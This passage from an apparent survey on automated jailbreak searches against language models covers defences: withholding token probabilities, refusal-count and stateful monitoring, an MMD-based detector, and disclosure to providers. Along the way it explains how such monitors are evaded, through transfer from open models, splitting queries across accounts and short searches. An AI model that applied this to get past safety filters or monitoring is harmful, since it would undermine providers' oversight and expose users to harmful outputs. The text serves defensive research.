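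AutoDAN's tests on new requests suggest how such a monitor might perform. Its prompts for Vicuna would work on about eight of ten new requests, and those for Llama 2 on about three. The monitor would therefore recognise a broadly useful jailbreak more easily than one that works on a single request. It runs these extra tests only after a reply looks harmful, which reduces the number of tests but means that it misses whatever the first check misses.

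### Limiting what the interface returns

A provider can also withhold token probabilities. AutoDAN needs them to compute fitness, and *SoK* notes that such signals make a search efficient. Confidence scores from a safety classifier deserve the same caution, because a search can use them to identify which failed prompts came closest to passing.

Withholding a model's output probabilities blocks searches that require them and gives others less information, but searches such as Open Sesame and RedDarwin can still run because they need only the model's replies. How much this defence helps is unknown, because existing comparisons of white-box and black-box attacks also change the algorithm or the starting prompts. Developers who use the probabilities for legitimate work, such as estimating how sure a model is, would also lose them.

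An attacker can avoid searching through the target model's interface by evolving prompts on an open model and then using them on the target. Angell and colleagues' training experiment suggests that this is harder to prevent than it might seem, because training one model on another's ordinary replies to harmless questions was enough to make it a better stand-in for the other.

### Detecting the search itself

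A long evolutionary search looks unusual because it sends many similar prompts and receives many refusals. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated search that needed about 660,000 queries to develop one jailbreak. The paper says that so many queries would trigger many safety flags, that batch monitoring might detect the attack, and that many real services would ban the account.

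A service could detect this kind of search simply by counting refusals. Suppose it flags any user who gets ten or more refusals in 200 messages. If an ordinary user has a 1% chance of a refusal on each message, the chance of being wrongly flagged is about 1 in 25,000, or about 40 users in a million. A search whose first ten prompts are all refused would reach the limit on its tenth message.

This estimate is too optimistic because real refusals aren't independent. A novelist or security researcher may receive many refusals in one afternoon, and authorised testers will look exactly like attackers. A provider could reduce these false alarms by also checking whether the refused prompts are close variants of each other.

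In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) call a defence stateful if it examines a user's past queries together. Researchers had previously used stateful defences mainly for image models. Brown and colleagues found that individual jailbreak prompts are easier to detect than harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions, so split tasks are the strongest reason to use stateful monitoring. They note that attackers can break up their query history by changing accounts.

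To catch a search spread over several accounts, a provider has to compare traffic from many users. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which someone sends queries to copy a model. It compares a window of recent queries with past harmless ones using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(b, b′) + mean k(w, w′) − 2 × mean k(b, w)

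Here b and b′ are harmless queries, w and w′ are queries from the window, and k measures how similar two queries are. Suppose k averages 0.8 between two search prompts, but 0.2 between two harmless queries or between a harmless query and a search prompt. A window containing only search prompts then scores 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a window containing only harmless queries scores zero. If search prompts make up 10% of the window, the score is 0.006, a hundredth as much as when they fill it.

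The detector still worked on mixed traffic from several users across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries. It needs only harmless queries to set its alarm threshold, so the provider doesn't have to know the attack in advance. Those tests involved model copying. A jailbreak search might be easier to detect because its prompts are more alike, or harder because it sends fewer of them.

The main difficulty for monitoring is that the number of queries varies widely. Open Sesame's smallest run makes 50,000 calls to the target, but ForgeDAN needs at most 42 replies, and RedDarwin's agent used no more than ten calls per request. An attacker who searches on an open model might send the real target only one prompt. Monitoring therefore works best against long searches on the target. It pushes attackers towards short searches and transfer, where success depends more on how well the target resists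 each prompt.

### Telling the provider

Researchers who find a jailbreak can warn the provider before publishing, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG. Nasr and colleagues explained the purpose and scope of the human competition to the providers whose models they used in it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* thanks Anthropic for sharing early findings from its work on defences, so Anthropic had begun to examine the attack before the paper appeared.

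Other papers emphasise the value of open publication. Liu and colleagues argue that AutoDAN adds little immediate danger, because attackers can already get harmful text from open models without safety training, and people post new hand-written jailbreaks every day. Their ethics statement doesn't mention notifying OpenAI, although they report success against GPT-3.5. The argument is also less convincing for a closed model with more knowledge than the open ones, since its answers may not be available elsewhere.

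A provider can quickly block a particular prompt, but a search method can produce replacements. A useful report therefore includes the algorithm, its query budget and transcripts of failed attempts, so the provider can repeat the search after changing its safeguards. Advance notice helps less with open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
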